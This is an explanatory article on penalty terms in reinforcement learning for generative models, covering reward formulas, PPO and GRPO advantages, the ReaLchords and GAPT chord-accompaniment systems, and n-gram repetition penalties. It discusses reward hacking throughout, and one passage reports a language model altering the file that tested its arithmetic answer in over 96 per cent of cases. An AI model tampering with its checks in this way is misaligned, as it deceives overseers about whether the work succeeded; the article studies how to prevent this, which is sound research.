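# Hand-built penalties in reinforcement learning for generative models: choosing their strength and checking their side effects

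## What a penalty term is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of generative models, which produce text, music or speech, usually apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of existing texts or recordings. They use it to get results that imitation does not guarantee, such as correct answers to mathematics problems or chords that fit a melody.

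Training a model to raise its score has well-known side effects. The model can learn to repeat itself, fall silent or stop after a few words and still score well. Designers often respond by adding a penalty term, a hand-written rule that subtracts from the score when an output has a specific fault. The rule is usually quick to write, but deciding how much it should subtract is harder because the right amount depends on everything else in the score.

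### The training loop

A generative model produces its output one token at a time. A token is a small unit of output, such as a word fragment or a short slice of harmony. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and everything generated so far. The computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process until it draws the end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*, and one complete output sampled from it during training is called a *rollout*.

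Training runs in a loop. The policy generates rollouts for a batch of prompts, a program or a second model scores each one, and the algorithm updates the policy's parameters so that rollouts that scored better than expected become more probable and the others less probable. The updated policy then generates new rollouts. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a system that splits this work between generators that produce completions, verifiers that score them and trainers that update the parameters. The loop never gives the policy an example answer to copy, so it can only strengthen or weaken behaviour that appeared in the samples.

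Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the update:

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \text{average of } \left(\hat A_t \times \nabla_\theta \log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gave to the token drawn at step $t$, given $s_t$, the prompt plus the output so far. Moving the parameters $\theta$ along the gradient of $\log p_t$ makes that token more probable. The formula multiplies this gradient by the *advantage* $\hat A_t$, which is how much better or worse the rollout scored than expected, and averages the result over all the tokens in the batch. A positive advantage moves the parameters along the gradient, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The reward enters the formula only through the advantages, so a penalty inside the reward can affect the model only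 by changing them.

### The total reward

For an output $y$, the usual total reward is

$$R(y) = T(y) - w_1P_1(y) - w_2P_2(y) - \dots$$

$T$ is the *task reward*, the main score the designer wants to raise. Each $P$ is a penalty term, which is zero when the fault it penalizes is absent, and each $w$ is its *penalty weight*. Many papers write the penalty as a negative number and add it, which is equivalent. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) uses a typical version, a weighted sum of scores for correctness, length and format.

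Designers partly choose what counts as the task and what counts as a penalty. *ToolSciVer* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, treats a readable answer format as part of the task and has separate terms for excessive length and faulty use of tools. Some recipes multiply terms instead of adding them. The reward for *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, is an accuracy score times a format score, so there is no weight between the two to set.

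The weight of a penalty is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the task reward. Mistral gives 0.1 for correct format and another 0.9 for a correct answer, and its length penalty subtracts at most 0.1 as the output nears the maximum length. Ignoring a small bonus for keeping to one language, a correct answer that reaches the limit earns 0.9, while a short wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The penalty can therefore affect which of two correct answers scores higher, but it can't make a wrong answer outscore a correct one. In *MAGE* (2026), a method for training game-playing language agents, success earns 10 and failure earns −10, so a length penalty of at most 1 is even smaller relative to the task reward.

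*ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for training models to answer medical questions, has a far harsher penalty relative to its task score. The task score runs from −1 to 1, and the length penalty starts after 6,144 tokens and reaches 1 at 8,192. A response that satisfied every criterion but ran to 8,192 tokens would net zero, the same as a short response that addressed none of them and got nothing wrong.

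Beside this sum there is often a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's token probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. With it, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own outputs of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. A token to which the policy gives twice the reference probability contributes log 2, about 0.69. The KL penalty has its own coefficient and needs no description of any fault.

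### Two ways of computing the advantage

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come from any point in the output. This prediction is the value estimate, $V(s_t)$. For text, the reward usually arrives only at the end, and if the algorithm does not discount later rewards, the simplest form of the advantage is $R(y) - V(s_t)$. If the network predicts 0.6 halfway through an answer and the finished answer earns 0.8, the token drawn at that point has an advantage of +0.2. In its usual setting, PPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20 per cent in each round of updates.

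The value network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and training it costs memory and computation. DeepSeek's researchers dropped it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several rollouts for one prompt and uses their average as the expectation. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

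where $r_i$ is that rollout's total reward and std is the standard deviation. Every token of the rollout gets the same advantage. If four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the one success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. This step is *group normalisation*.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the rollouts for one prompt siblings. Under GRPO, a rollout gains probability when it scores better than its siblings, even if its score is low in absolute terms. This comparison needs a reasonable number of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods.

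*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *Aryabhata 2* compute the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. This choice matters for penalties because the division can magnify a small penalty or shrink a large one.

### Why repetition, silence and early endings appear

A task reward measures a few properties of an output and leaves the rest unscored. For example, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a reward for correct answers is the same whether the model used 50 tokens or 2,000, so it does not encourage brevity. The reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) omits even medical correctness, so the policy has to rely on earlier training for its facts. That reward consists entirely of surface rules, which give points for length up to 50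 words, varied vocabulary and punctuation, and deduct 0.3 for answers under five words.

Silence and early endings come from a related gap, since a scorer that evaluates what is present may not penalize what is missing. For a music model, a wrong chord lowers the reward, but a rest may lower it less. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, believe this kind of trade-off explains why their model waits through the first few beats. An early end-of-sequence token can work the same way because it prevents later mistakes that would lower the score.

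In other cases the task reward directly favours the fault. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a recording. Its metric ignores synonyms, while each additional word raises the chance of matching the right answer, so the model produced long lists of redundant emotion words. The researchers tried three length penalties of increasing strength. All three stopped the overlong lists, and the performance score fell slightly, from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. Some of that drop may not reflect worse performance, since the metric had rewarded the redundant words. However, the strictest penalty also made the reward itself deteriorate during training.

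*Reward hacking* is earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. It requires no intention, because the update rule strengthens whatever scored well. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to turn written descriptions into formal process models, with and without a penalty of 1 for invalid outputs. Without the penalty, Qwen 2.5 14B hacked the reward by settling on one small template for every input, however complex the description. The template met about 12 of 16 syntactic rules and did very well on a second measure that favours small process models. With the penalty, the template did not appear. Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same way, showed no such effect, because its earlier training had already made invalid outputs rare. Whether a penalty is needed therefore depends on the starting model as well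 as on the reward.

### What a hand-built penalty is not

A learned reward model is a neural network trained to score outputs, often from people's comparisons between pairs of them. It can judge qualities that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as helpfulness, but its errors are hard to inspect. A hand-built penalty covers one fault, and anyone can read it. Training often uses both. *DeepSeek-V3.2* used rules, including a length penalty, for reasoning and agent tasks and a learned reward model for general ones. It also introduced an experimental variant, Speciale, trained with a weaker length penalty to study longer reasoning.

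KL and entropy terms act on the policy's probabilities, not on a specific fault in the finished output such as repeated phrases or silent bars. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and an *entropy term* adds a bonus for a wider spread so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Both terms can be set independently of a hand-built penalty. *ConRub-Med*, for example, uses a length penalty with weight 1 and sets both the KL and entropy coefficients to zero.

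Use of the KL penalty varies. Mistral's engineers removed it because the policy drifted far from the reference anyway and keeping a second model took too much computation. DeepSeek's researchers found that a weak KL penalty or none could work better for mathematics. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed when rewards were rare. That paper's experiments trained models from scratch and measured the divergence from the policy that had just generated the rollouts, so they are weak evidence about a pretrained model held near a fixed reference.

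A useful KL penalty may still fail to stop a specific fault. Wu and colleagues used one throughout, but their model was silent about 28 per cent of the time without hand-built penalties, against about 5 per cent with them. Other terms can also replace a KL penalty. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training that starts directly from a base model. The researchers considered the usual KL penalty inapplicable there. They relied instead on a learned reward model to keep the text readable and added hand-written penalties for format and length.

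Text-generation software also offers a setting called a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared during generation. It does not change the model's parameters, so the model repeats itself as before if a user switches the setting off. The setting can still interfere with training if someone leaves it on while sampling rollouts. DeepSeek's researchers had a similar problem with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. The policy that generated the rollouts no longer matched the policy being trained, and they had to apply the same restriction to both. A repetition setting would create a similar mismatch, and it would also reduce repetition in the rollouts, leaving less for the penalty term to penalize.

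### How the weight decides what the policy learns

For example, a model might produce two rollouts for the same prompt. Output A has a task reward of 0.8 but repeats a phrase, which gives it a penalty term of 0.3. Output B has a task reward of 0.6 and no repetition. With penalty weight $w$, A's total is $0.8 - 0.3w$ and B's is always 0.6. The totals are equal when $0.3w = 0.2$, or $w \approx 0.67$.

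| Penalty weight | Total for A | Total for B | Advantage of A (total minus group mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.025 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.050 |

At a weight of 0.5, the penalty subtracts 0.15 from the reward of every output like A, but training still makes the repetition more probable. Above a weight of 0.67, the advantage of these outputs becomes negative, and training makes the repetition less probable. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation would change their size but not their signs.

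The crossing point applies only to this pair. If the group also includes a third rollout, C, with a total of 0.2 and no penalty, the group mean drops. At a weight of 1, A scores below B but above the mean of 0.43, so its advantage is positive again. Training would lower A's probability only at weights above 1.33.

Real training shows the same dependence on the weight, though less neatly. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long documents. One reward term encouraged the model to draw on relevant passages but also encouraged copying in general, and a penalty discouraged it from repeating irrelevant passages. With the reward term's weight at 0.1, the average score across four benchmarks was 78.4 at a penalty weight of 0.1, 81.3 at 0.3, and 80.5 at 0.5. On this task, too weak a penalty lowered the score more than one that was somewhat too strong.

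## A complete example: three penalties in a chord-accompaniment model

ReaLchords is a small neural network that accompanies a melody with chords while a musician is still playing it. Wu and colleagues trained it with three hand-built penalties for overlong chords, silence and early endings. They published the threshold and coefficient of each rule and retrained the model without the penalties, so a reader can see which fault each rule targeted and its measured effect. GAPT, a successor from some of the same researchers, kept modified versions of the rules and added a learned reward for a fault the rules did not address.

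### The model and its task reward

ReaLchords divides time into sixteenth-note frames, four to a beat, and its longest output is 256 frames, or 64 beats. In every frame the policy starts a chord, holds the current one or stays silent, and it has to choose before it receives the melody note for that frame. Wu and colleagues first trained it to imitate the chords in Hooktheory, a collection of about 38,000 melodies with chords, mostly from popular songs. The resulting model adapted poorly, continuing its own progression even when its first few chords clashed with the melody. In reinforcement learning the policy generated whole accompaniments by building on its own earlier choices, including mistakes, so training could reinforce the accompaniments that recovered from them.

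The task reward comes from two learned reward models that need no human ratings. One turns the melody and chords into vectors and returns their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. The other returns the probability that the melody and chords belong together rather than being paired at random. The ReaLchords-M variant also uses versions of both models that score shorter fragments, so a brief mistake lowers the total reward less.

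The KL penalty in ReaLchords uses an unusual reference model, a teacher that sees the whole melody in advance. The policy learns to anticipate the melody by matching the teacher's probabilities, a method called distillation. Some simpler variants used the pretrained model as the reference instead. In those variants, the researchers found that training without a KL penalty was unstable, as in the earlier music model Sequence Tutor. The policy produced invalid sequences, such as a held chord that had never started.

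### Where the thresholds came from

The repetition rule gives −1 for each token in a chord that lasts longer than 32 frames, or eight beats. Wu and colleagues chose this limit because longer chords are rare in the training songs.

The silence rule gives −1 for each silent frame, but only if the accompaniment is silent under a sounding melody in more than 4 per cent of frames, which is the rate in the training songs. The rule skips the first eight frames because the policy has received little or no melody to respond to by then.

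The early-ending penalty is −1 for every frame between the policy's end-of-sequence token and the end of the melody. It needs no statistics from the data because the melody determines the correct length.

The silence rule therefore allows an ordinary amount of silence, but the repetition rule makes no allowance for ordinary repetition. A single chord held for 33 frames breaks it, even in a song where a human musician would have held the chord just as long.

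### What one breach costs

Wu and colleagues multiply the reward models' scores by 50, so the two models in ReaLchords can contribute at most 100 points together. The early-ending penalty has a coefficient of 20. The other two penalties each have a coefficient of 2 in ReaLchords and 10 in ReaLchords-M. The table gives the resulting penalties for a 256-frame output, assuming that the melody sounds throughout and that the 4 per cent applies to all 256 frames, which puts the limit at 10.24 silent frames.

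| Behaviour | Penalty term | Cost in ReaLchords | Cost in ReaLchords-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 silent frames after the opening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 silent frames after the opening | 11 | 22 | 110 |
| One chord held for 32 frames | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One chord held for 33 frames | 33 | 66 | 330 |
| Ending one beat early | 4 | 80 | 80 |
| Ending halfway through | 128 | 2,560 | 2,560 |

The eleventh silent frame lowers the reward by 22 points because the penalty then applies to the previous ten as well. Each further silent frame lowers it by only 2. To offset the 22 points, the probability from the second reward model would have to rise by 0.44, a large musical improvement to expect from one extra rest. Two almost identical rollouts can thus receive very different rewards. The algorithm also applies the sum of all rewards and penalties at the last token, so the score doesn't show which frame crossed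 the limit. The policy can only learn this from the average over many rollouts.

The repetition rule has a similar jump if every frame of an overlong chord counts, as its wording implies. If only the frames beyond the 32nd count, the penalty for the 33-frame chord would be 2 points instead of 66. Anyone reimplementing the rule would have to choose between these readings first.

Early endings are in effect forbidden. Stopping five frames before the melody costs 100 points, as much as a perfect accompaniment can earn.

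The coefficients of 2 and 10 seem to follow the number of reward models. Experiments with a single reward model used a coefficient of 1 for silence and repetition, and ReaLchords has two reward models and a coefficient of 2. ReaLchords-M would have ten reward models if it uses both types at all five lengths that the researchers trained. If the models' scores add up, the highest possible task reward rises from 100 in ReaLchords to 500 in ReaLchords-M, and the eleventh silent frame brings a penalty of 22 per cent of that maximum in both systems. The early-ending coefficient stayed at 20, so that penalty is a fifth as strong relative to the task reward in ReaLchords-M, though still severe.

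The KL coefficient was also fixed, at 0.5. When the policy gives a chord token twice the teacher's probability, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35. If this happened at all 256 frames and the penalties added up, the total would be about 89 points. The penalty for a moderate difference from the teacher throughout a song can therefore be about as large as the entire task reward in ReaLchords.

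### Training with and without the penalties

To see what each penalty contributes, Wu and colleagues removed the penalties cumulatively (an ablation), so the effect of each one is the difference between neighbouring rows of the ReaLchords results below. Harmony is the percentage of time the current melody note belongs to the current chord.

| System | Harmony (%) | Silence (%) | Long chords (%) | Early stops (%) |
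|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real music (test songs) | 70.94 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Pretrained policy | 36.99 | 7.31 | 1.67 | 21.66 |
| Teacher | 63.73 | 2.91 | 0.73 | 2.62 |
| Distillation only, all penalties | 46.54 | 4.55 | 1.51 | 0 |
| Distillation only, no penalties | 45.96 | 32.67 | 0 | 0.38 |
| ReaLchords, all penalties | 48.17 | 4.90 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Without repetition penalty | 48.19 | 4.81 | 0.78 | 0 |
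| Without repetition and silence penalties | 46.38 | 26.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Without any penalties | 46.92 | 27.85 | 0.29 | 0 |

The silence penalty has by far the clearest effect. The accompaniment is silent 4.8 per cent of the time with it and 26.5 per cent without it. In a full-length output, 26.5 per cent is about 68 frames, or 17 beats, mostly in one long stretch at the beginning. At a coefficient of 2, the penalty for those frames would be about 136 points, more than the reward models could offset.

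The harmony score drops by less than two points when the accompaniment becomes silent for a quarter of the time, because the metric excludes every frame in which either the melody or the chords are silent. A reviewer who looked only at harmony would have rated the two versions about equally.

The models in the distillation-only rows never received a reward for coherence, yet without penalties they were silent even more often, 32.67 per cent of the time. Their teacher was silent only 2.91 per cent of the time. The reward models therefore can't be the only cause of silence. Perhaps after several rests the teacher gives a high probability to another rest, so the policy can match the teacher by staying silent, without predicting anything about the melody. If so, the KL penalty helped to cause the silence in this system.

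The repetition penalty reduces long chords too much. Their rate is 0.71 per cent in real songs, 0.78 per cent in ReaLchords without the penalty, and 0.02 per cent with it. The unpenalised model was already close to real music, and the penalty nearly eliminated something that musicians occasionally do. Wu and colleagues nevertheless count the lower figure as evidence that the penalty is needed. A tolerance like the one for silence, set at about 0.7 per cent, would have made the target the natural rate instead of zero.

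The silence penalty may have made long chords more common. Long chords rise from 0.32 to 0.78 per cent when the penalty is present, perhaps because holding a chord is the easiest way to fill a frame that would otherwise be silent. The differences are small, and the ablation results include no measure of variation across repeated runs.

Wu and colleagues write that many outputs stop early without the penalty, but their results do not support this. In ReaLchords, the rate of early endings is zero with or without the penalty. Distillation without penalties has a rate of only 0.38 per cent, compared with 21.66 per cent for the pretrained policy, so distillation probably fixed most of the problem. The teacher's input shows where the melody ends, and the teacher rarely stops before that point, so a premature end-of-sequence token makes the policy differ sharply from the teacher. The penalty could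 still have mattered in the simpler variants, which the ablation does not cover. Their reference model was the pretrained policy, which itself stopped early in a fifth of outputs.

### Opening silence and low diversity

Even with all penalties active, ReaLchords often waits through the first few beats, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the low reward for a bad guess. The silence rule also allows some waiting because it exempts the first eight frames. If those do not count towards the 4 per cent, the policy can rest for about ten more without penalty, or roughly four and a half beats in total. Whether this is a fault is partly a matter of taste, since human improvisers also tend to wait when they play with a stranger.

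Low diversity is a bigger problem. The researchers measured it by the entropy of chord lengths, which was 2.19 in real songs and 1.35 in ReaLchords, equivalent to about nine and four equally common lengths. ReaLchords mostly held its chords for two or four beats, well inside the eight-beat limit, so the repetition rule didn't penalise them. Entropy was 1.80 for distillation alone and 1.56 for the two reward models without the teacher, and Wu and colleagues suspect that combining the two objectives drives the policy towards safe progressions. In the ablation, removing all the penalties raised entropy only from 1.25 to 1.46. The 95 per cent interval for ReaLchords over three runs was ±0.30, so this increase is weak evidence that the penalties reduce diversity.

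A listening test did not reveal the problem. Ten musicians compared pairs of eight-second clips and preferred ReaLchords to both the pretrained policy and distillation alone. A listener has little chance to notice in eight seconds that a progression never changes.

In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues kept all their own penalties and tried to reproduce the reward from *RL-Duet*, an earlier live accompaniment system by Jiang, Jin and colleagues. The policy played one chord over and over. The eight-beat rule may have failed to catch this because ReaLchords has separate tokens for starting and holding a chord. A policy that restarts the same chord every two beats never holds it for more than eight frames.

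### GAPT and its discriminator

Wu, Brade and colleagues describe GAPT in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026). They retrained the ReaLchords design with PPO, keeping the early-ending rule and the silence rule with its 4 per cent limit. They changed the repetition rule to apply when the same chord occurred more than four times in a row, and added a rule that penalised invalid sequences.

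A musician who tried the retrained ReaLchords in the study complained that it kept playing "the same two chords". The new repetition rule probably can't catch this, though the researchers don't say so. Its count restarts whenever the chord changes, so a policy that alternates between C major and G major for the whole song never breaks the rule. The old eight-beat rule wouldn't catch it either, provided each chord is short.

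A designer could write another rule against alternation, but the policy might then settle on a cycle of three chords. GAPT instead trains a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. If the policy alternates between two chords much more often than real songs do, that difference becomes evidence the discriminator can use, and nobody has to describe it in advance. Its output $D(y)$ is the estimated probability that the sequence $y$ is real, and the policy receives an extra reward of

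$$R_{\text{adv}}(y) = -\log(1 - D(y))$$

A sequence with $D = 0.1$ gets an *adversarial reward* of about 0.11, one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.69, and one with $D = 0.9$ gets 2.30. The total reward is the sum of this reward, the coherence score and the rule penalties, each with weight 1. GAPT averages its coherence scores and drops the multiplier of 50, so its weights are not directly comparable with those of ReaLchords.

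The discriminator has to keep learning, because a fixed one would only detect the faults of an earlier policy. But if it learns too fast, it gives every rollout a probability near zero, and the rewards no longer distinguish better rollouts from worse ones. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GAPT in two phases. During the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the adversarial reward had averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates, which corresponds to $D$ of about 0.63 if all rollouts score alike. This schedule produced 67 discriminator updates in 1,000 policy updates, 40 of them in the first phase.

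The discriminator receives the chords without the melody. When the researchers gave it both, the policy's diversity dropped from 26.6 to 23.5 on their measure. They suspect that the melody helped the discriminator memorise individual training songs.

### What the discriminator changed

Wu and colleagues measured GAPT's diversity with the Vendi score, an estimate of how many clearly different patterns a set of outputs contains. Harmony is again the share of time in which the chord contains the melody note, expressed here as a fraction. They tested on held-out songs from the training collections and on Wikifonia, a collection they had not used to train the chord policy.

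| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, retrained | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real music | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Diversity alone is a poor target, since the pretrained policy's output was more varied than real music but had the worst harmony. GAPT came close to the diversity of real music without losing harmony. The cleanest comparison is between GAPT with and without the discriminator, because both versions had the same training songs, rules and entropy bonus. Without the discriminator, that bonus was evidently not enough to keep the output varied.

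Over three training runs, mean diversity on the test songs was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it. This gain is well outside the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of about 1.5 and 1.1, respectively. The gain in harmony, from 0.477 to 0.497, is much less certain because GAPT's standard deviation was 0.017. The diversity score depends on an encoder from one of the reward models used in training, so it is not a fully independent measure.

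The discriminator also increased diversity when PPO was replaced with a GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Diversity was 16.9 without the discriminator and 26.6 with it. The researchers also checked whether larger chords had inflated GAPT's harmony score, since chords with more notes are more likely to contain the melody note. GAPT's chords averaged 3.18 different pitches, slightly fewer than the 3.28 in real songs, so this had not happened.

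Twelve experienced musicians then played with the pretrained policy, the retrained ReaLchords and GAPT, without knowing which was which. With each model, they played a fixed melody, improvised through a change of key and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They rated how well the harmony matched, how quickly the model adapted and how much control they felt they had. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three, and its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control, but not for harmony.

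This is encouraging for GAPT as a whole, but the study can't isolate the discriminator's effect. The musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacks it, and ReaLchords also had less varied training data than GAPT and no entropy bonus. The sessions also couldn't test the opening silence, because the interactive system always listened for eight beats before accompanying.

### Changing the weights in GAPT

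Wu and colleagues also varied the weights of GAPT's three reward components. The standard deviations over three standard runs roughly indicate which differences are meaningful.

| Setting | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1 | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Coherence weight 2 | 0.494 | 26.7 | 0.476 | 11.6 |
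| Rules weight 2 | 0.475 | 25.7 | 0.458 | 10.6 |
| Adversarial weight 2 | 0.456 | 26.3 | 0.449 | 11.2 |
| Invalid-output rule only | 0.488 | 25.1 | 0.461 | 10.4 |
| Standard deviation, all weights 1 | 0.017 | 1.5 | 0.014 | 0.3 |

Doubling the weight on the rules lowered both scores on both collections. The researchers conclude that strong rules discourage some chords that break a rule slightly but fit the melody, but the results are less clear. On the test songs, harmony fell by 0.022, a little more than one standard deviation, and the diversity score of 25.7 is slightly above the three-run average of 25.5 for the standard weights. Only the drop in diversity on Wikifonia is clearly larger than the normal variation. There is stronger evidence that too much weight on the discriminator reduces harmony, which fell by 0.041 on the test songs, more than two standard deviations.

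With all the rules removed, the policy produced structurally invalid sequences, and the researchers could not compute meaningful scores. The discriminator should recognise such sequences easily, since every real song is valid, but it probably failed to prevent them because the adversarial reward is never negative. The discriminator can withhold a bonus of one or two points from an invalid sequence, but it can't subtract points as a penalty can, so a high enough coherence score still makes the sequence worthwhile.

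Restoring only the rule against invalid sequences brought harmony and diversity on the test songs back to within one standard deviation of the full system. Diversity on Wikifonia remained lower. Wu and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that the other rules matter too, but this evidence is modest. The results also don't show that those rules are unnecessary, because neither score directly measures how often the policy falls silent or stops early.

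### The same approach in language models

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) also combines a discriminator with a rule-based reward, in this case for language models, but multiplies the two instead of adding them. An output earns zero if it fails an automatic check. Otherwise, it earns the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from a set of example answers.

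In one of their tasks, an arithmetic puzzle, the model also returned the file that tested its answer, so it could earn the reward by altering the test. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did this in more than 96 per cent of cases, and KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 made little difference. With the discriminator, the rate was 1 per cent and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent, even though a tenth of the example answers contained the cheat. Damani and colleagues think the KL penalty failed because it acts on individual tokens. An altered test can consist almost entirely of tokens to which the reference model also assigns high probability, so the penalty stays low even when the output as a whole is plainly wrong.

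Adding the rewards worked less well than multiplying them on this puzzle, because a cheating answer still got the reward for passing the altered test. The two methods gave similar results on a second task, which was to repair faulty programs. There the discriminator mainly rewarded small edits, which did not conflict with correcting the program.

The discriminator can also cause problems. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories and gave the discriminator the full text, it relied heavily on story length to tell human stories from generated ones. The length of the model's stories then swung during training, and the task reward suffered. The researchers got steadier results by giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. But someone had to choose which features to compare, which is some of the manual work a discriminator is supposed to save.

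## Writing a penalty against repetition

When a policy repeats itself, the cause is often in the reward or the starting model. Finding and removing that cause may make a penalty unnecessary, so this is worth trying first.

### Where the repetition comes from

Rewarding length is one cause of repetition. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with long chains of thought, the working a model writes before its final answer. When every correct answer earned 1, the working grew until it overran the space available, and accuracy fell. The researchers therefore made the reward depend on length. A correct answer earned 2 if the working was very short and 1 if it was near the limit of 14,336 tokens. A wrong answer lost 10 if the working was very short and almost nothing near the limit, to encourage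 longer thinking on questions the model was likely to get wrong. Any output that reached the limit lost 10.

Between these end points the reward follows a cosine curve. For a wrong answer of length $L$, with a limit of $L_{\max}$, it is

$$-5\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

A wrong answer that uses a quarter of the token limit scores −8.5, and one that uses three quarters scores −1.5. The extra 7,168 tokens raise a wrong answer's reward by 7.1 whatever they contain, but lower a correct answer's reward by only 0.7. If padding doesn't affect whether the answer is right, it raises the expected reward on every question that the model gets right less than about 91 per cent of the time.

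With enough training, the policy began to lengthen its working on hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. Yeo and colleagues counted uses of the word "alternatively" as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach, and these became rarer. They kept the length reward, because it had made training more stable, and added a penalty for repetition. Another option was to give every wrong answer the same score while still preferring short correct ones, but they did not test it, so it is unclear whether training would have been as stable.

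Some repetition disappears without a penalty. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with two different rewards, one for correct answers and the other only for a valid answer format and a moderate length. At the start, the outputs were highly repetitive, mainly because the model wrote the command that marks the final answer several times. The longest repeated passage, measured as a share of the output, shrank sharply within 15 training steps under both rewards and stayed low, although neither reward included a repetition penalty. A penalty added at the start would probably have been wrongly credited with this drop.

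The length reward in that experiment peaks at half the maximum length, so padding beyond that point lowers the score. When Xin and colleagues tried a reward that rose steadily with length, 52.9 per cent of outputs reached the maximum by step 54. Even with the peaked reward, the model solved the same equation again and again on some hard problems, and the researchers suspect that it was exploiting the reward. Average repetition across a benchmark can stay low even when a few hard problems produce loops.

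A designer can tell these cases apart by measuring repetition in the starting model and over the first few dozen updates, separately for right and wrong answers. Repetition that fades in both groups needs no penalty. If repetition grows mainly in long wrong answers, the designer should first check whether the reward favors longer answers.

### From repeated notes to repeated phrases

The early penalties of this kind come from music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a melody model with music-theory rules, one of which penalised a note played more than four times in a row without a rest or a held note. The share of notes that broke this rule fell from about 63 per cent before the training to below 0.1 per cent afterwards in all three versions trained. *Sequence Tutor* divided the total from all the rules by a single constant, then added the result to the log-probability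 that the original model gave the note. A smaller constant strengthened every rule at once, so changing it could not adjust the repetition rule alone. *RL-Duet*, a live accompaniment system by Jiang and colleagues, subtracted 1 for each note repeated too often.

Counting consecutive copies catches a repeated note but not a repeated phrase. In "the cat sat on the cat sat on", no word follows itself. Text penalties therefore usually count *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. This also catches alternation, which the chord rules in GAPT missed. A 16-chord sequence that alternates between two chords contains 14 three-chord runs, but only two different ones. However, a four-chord progression played four times contains only four different runs, and many popular songs are built that way. An n-gram rule strict enough to stop the alternation would also penalise a good deal of ordinary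 music.

### The n-gram formula

A common version of the penalty is

$$\text{penalty} = m \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the repetition score. It is 0 when every n-gram is different and approaches 1 when the output repeats one short phrase indefinitely. The constant $m$ is the largest possible penalty and has the same role as a penalty weight.

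For example, with $n = 3$, the text "the cat sat on the cat sat on the cat sat" has nine trigrams, since a trigram can start at any of its 11 words except the last two. Only four are distinct: "the cat sat", "cat sat on", "sat on the" and "on the cat". The score is $1 - 4/9$, or about 0.56. With $m = 1$, the text loses about 0.56 points.

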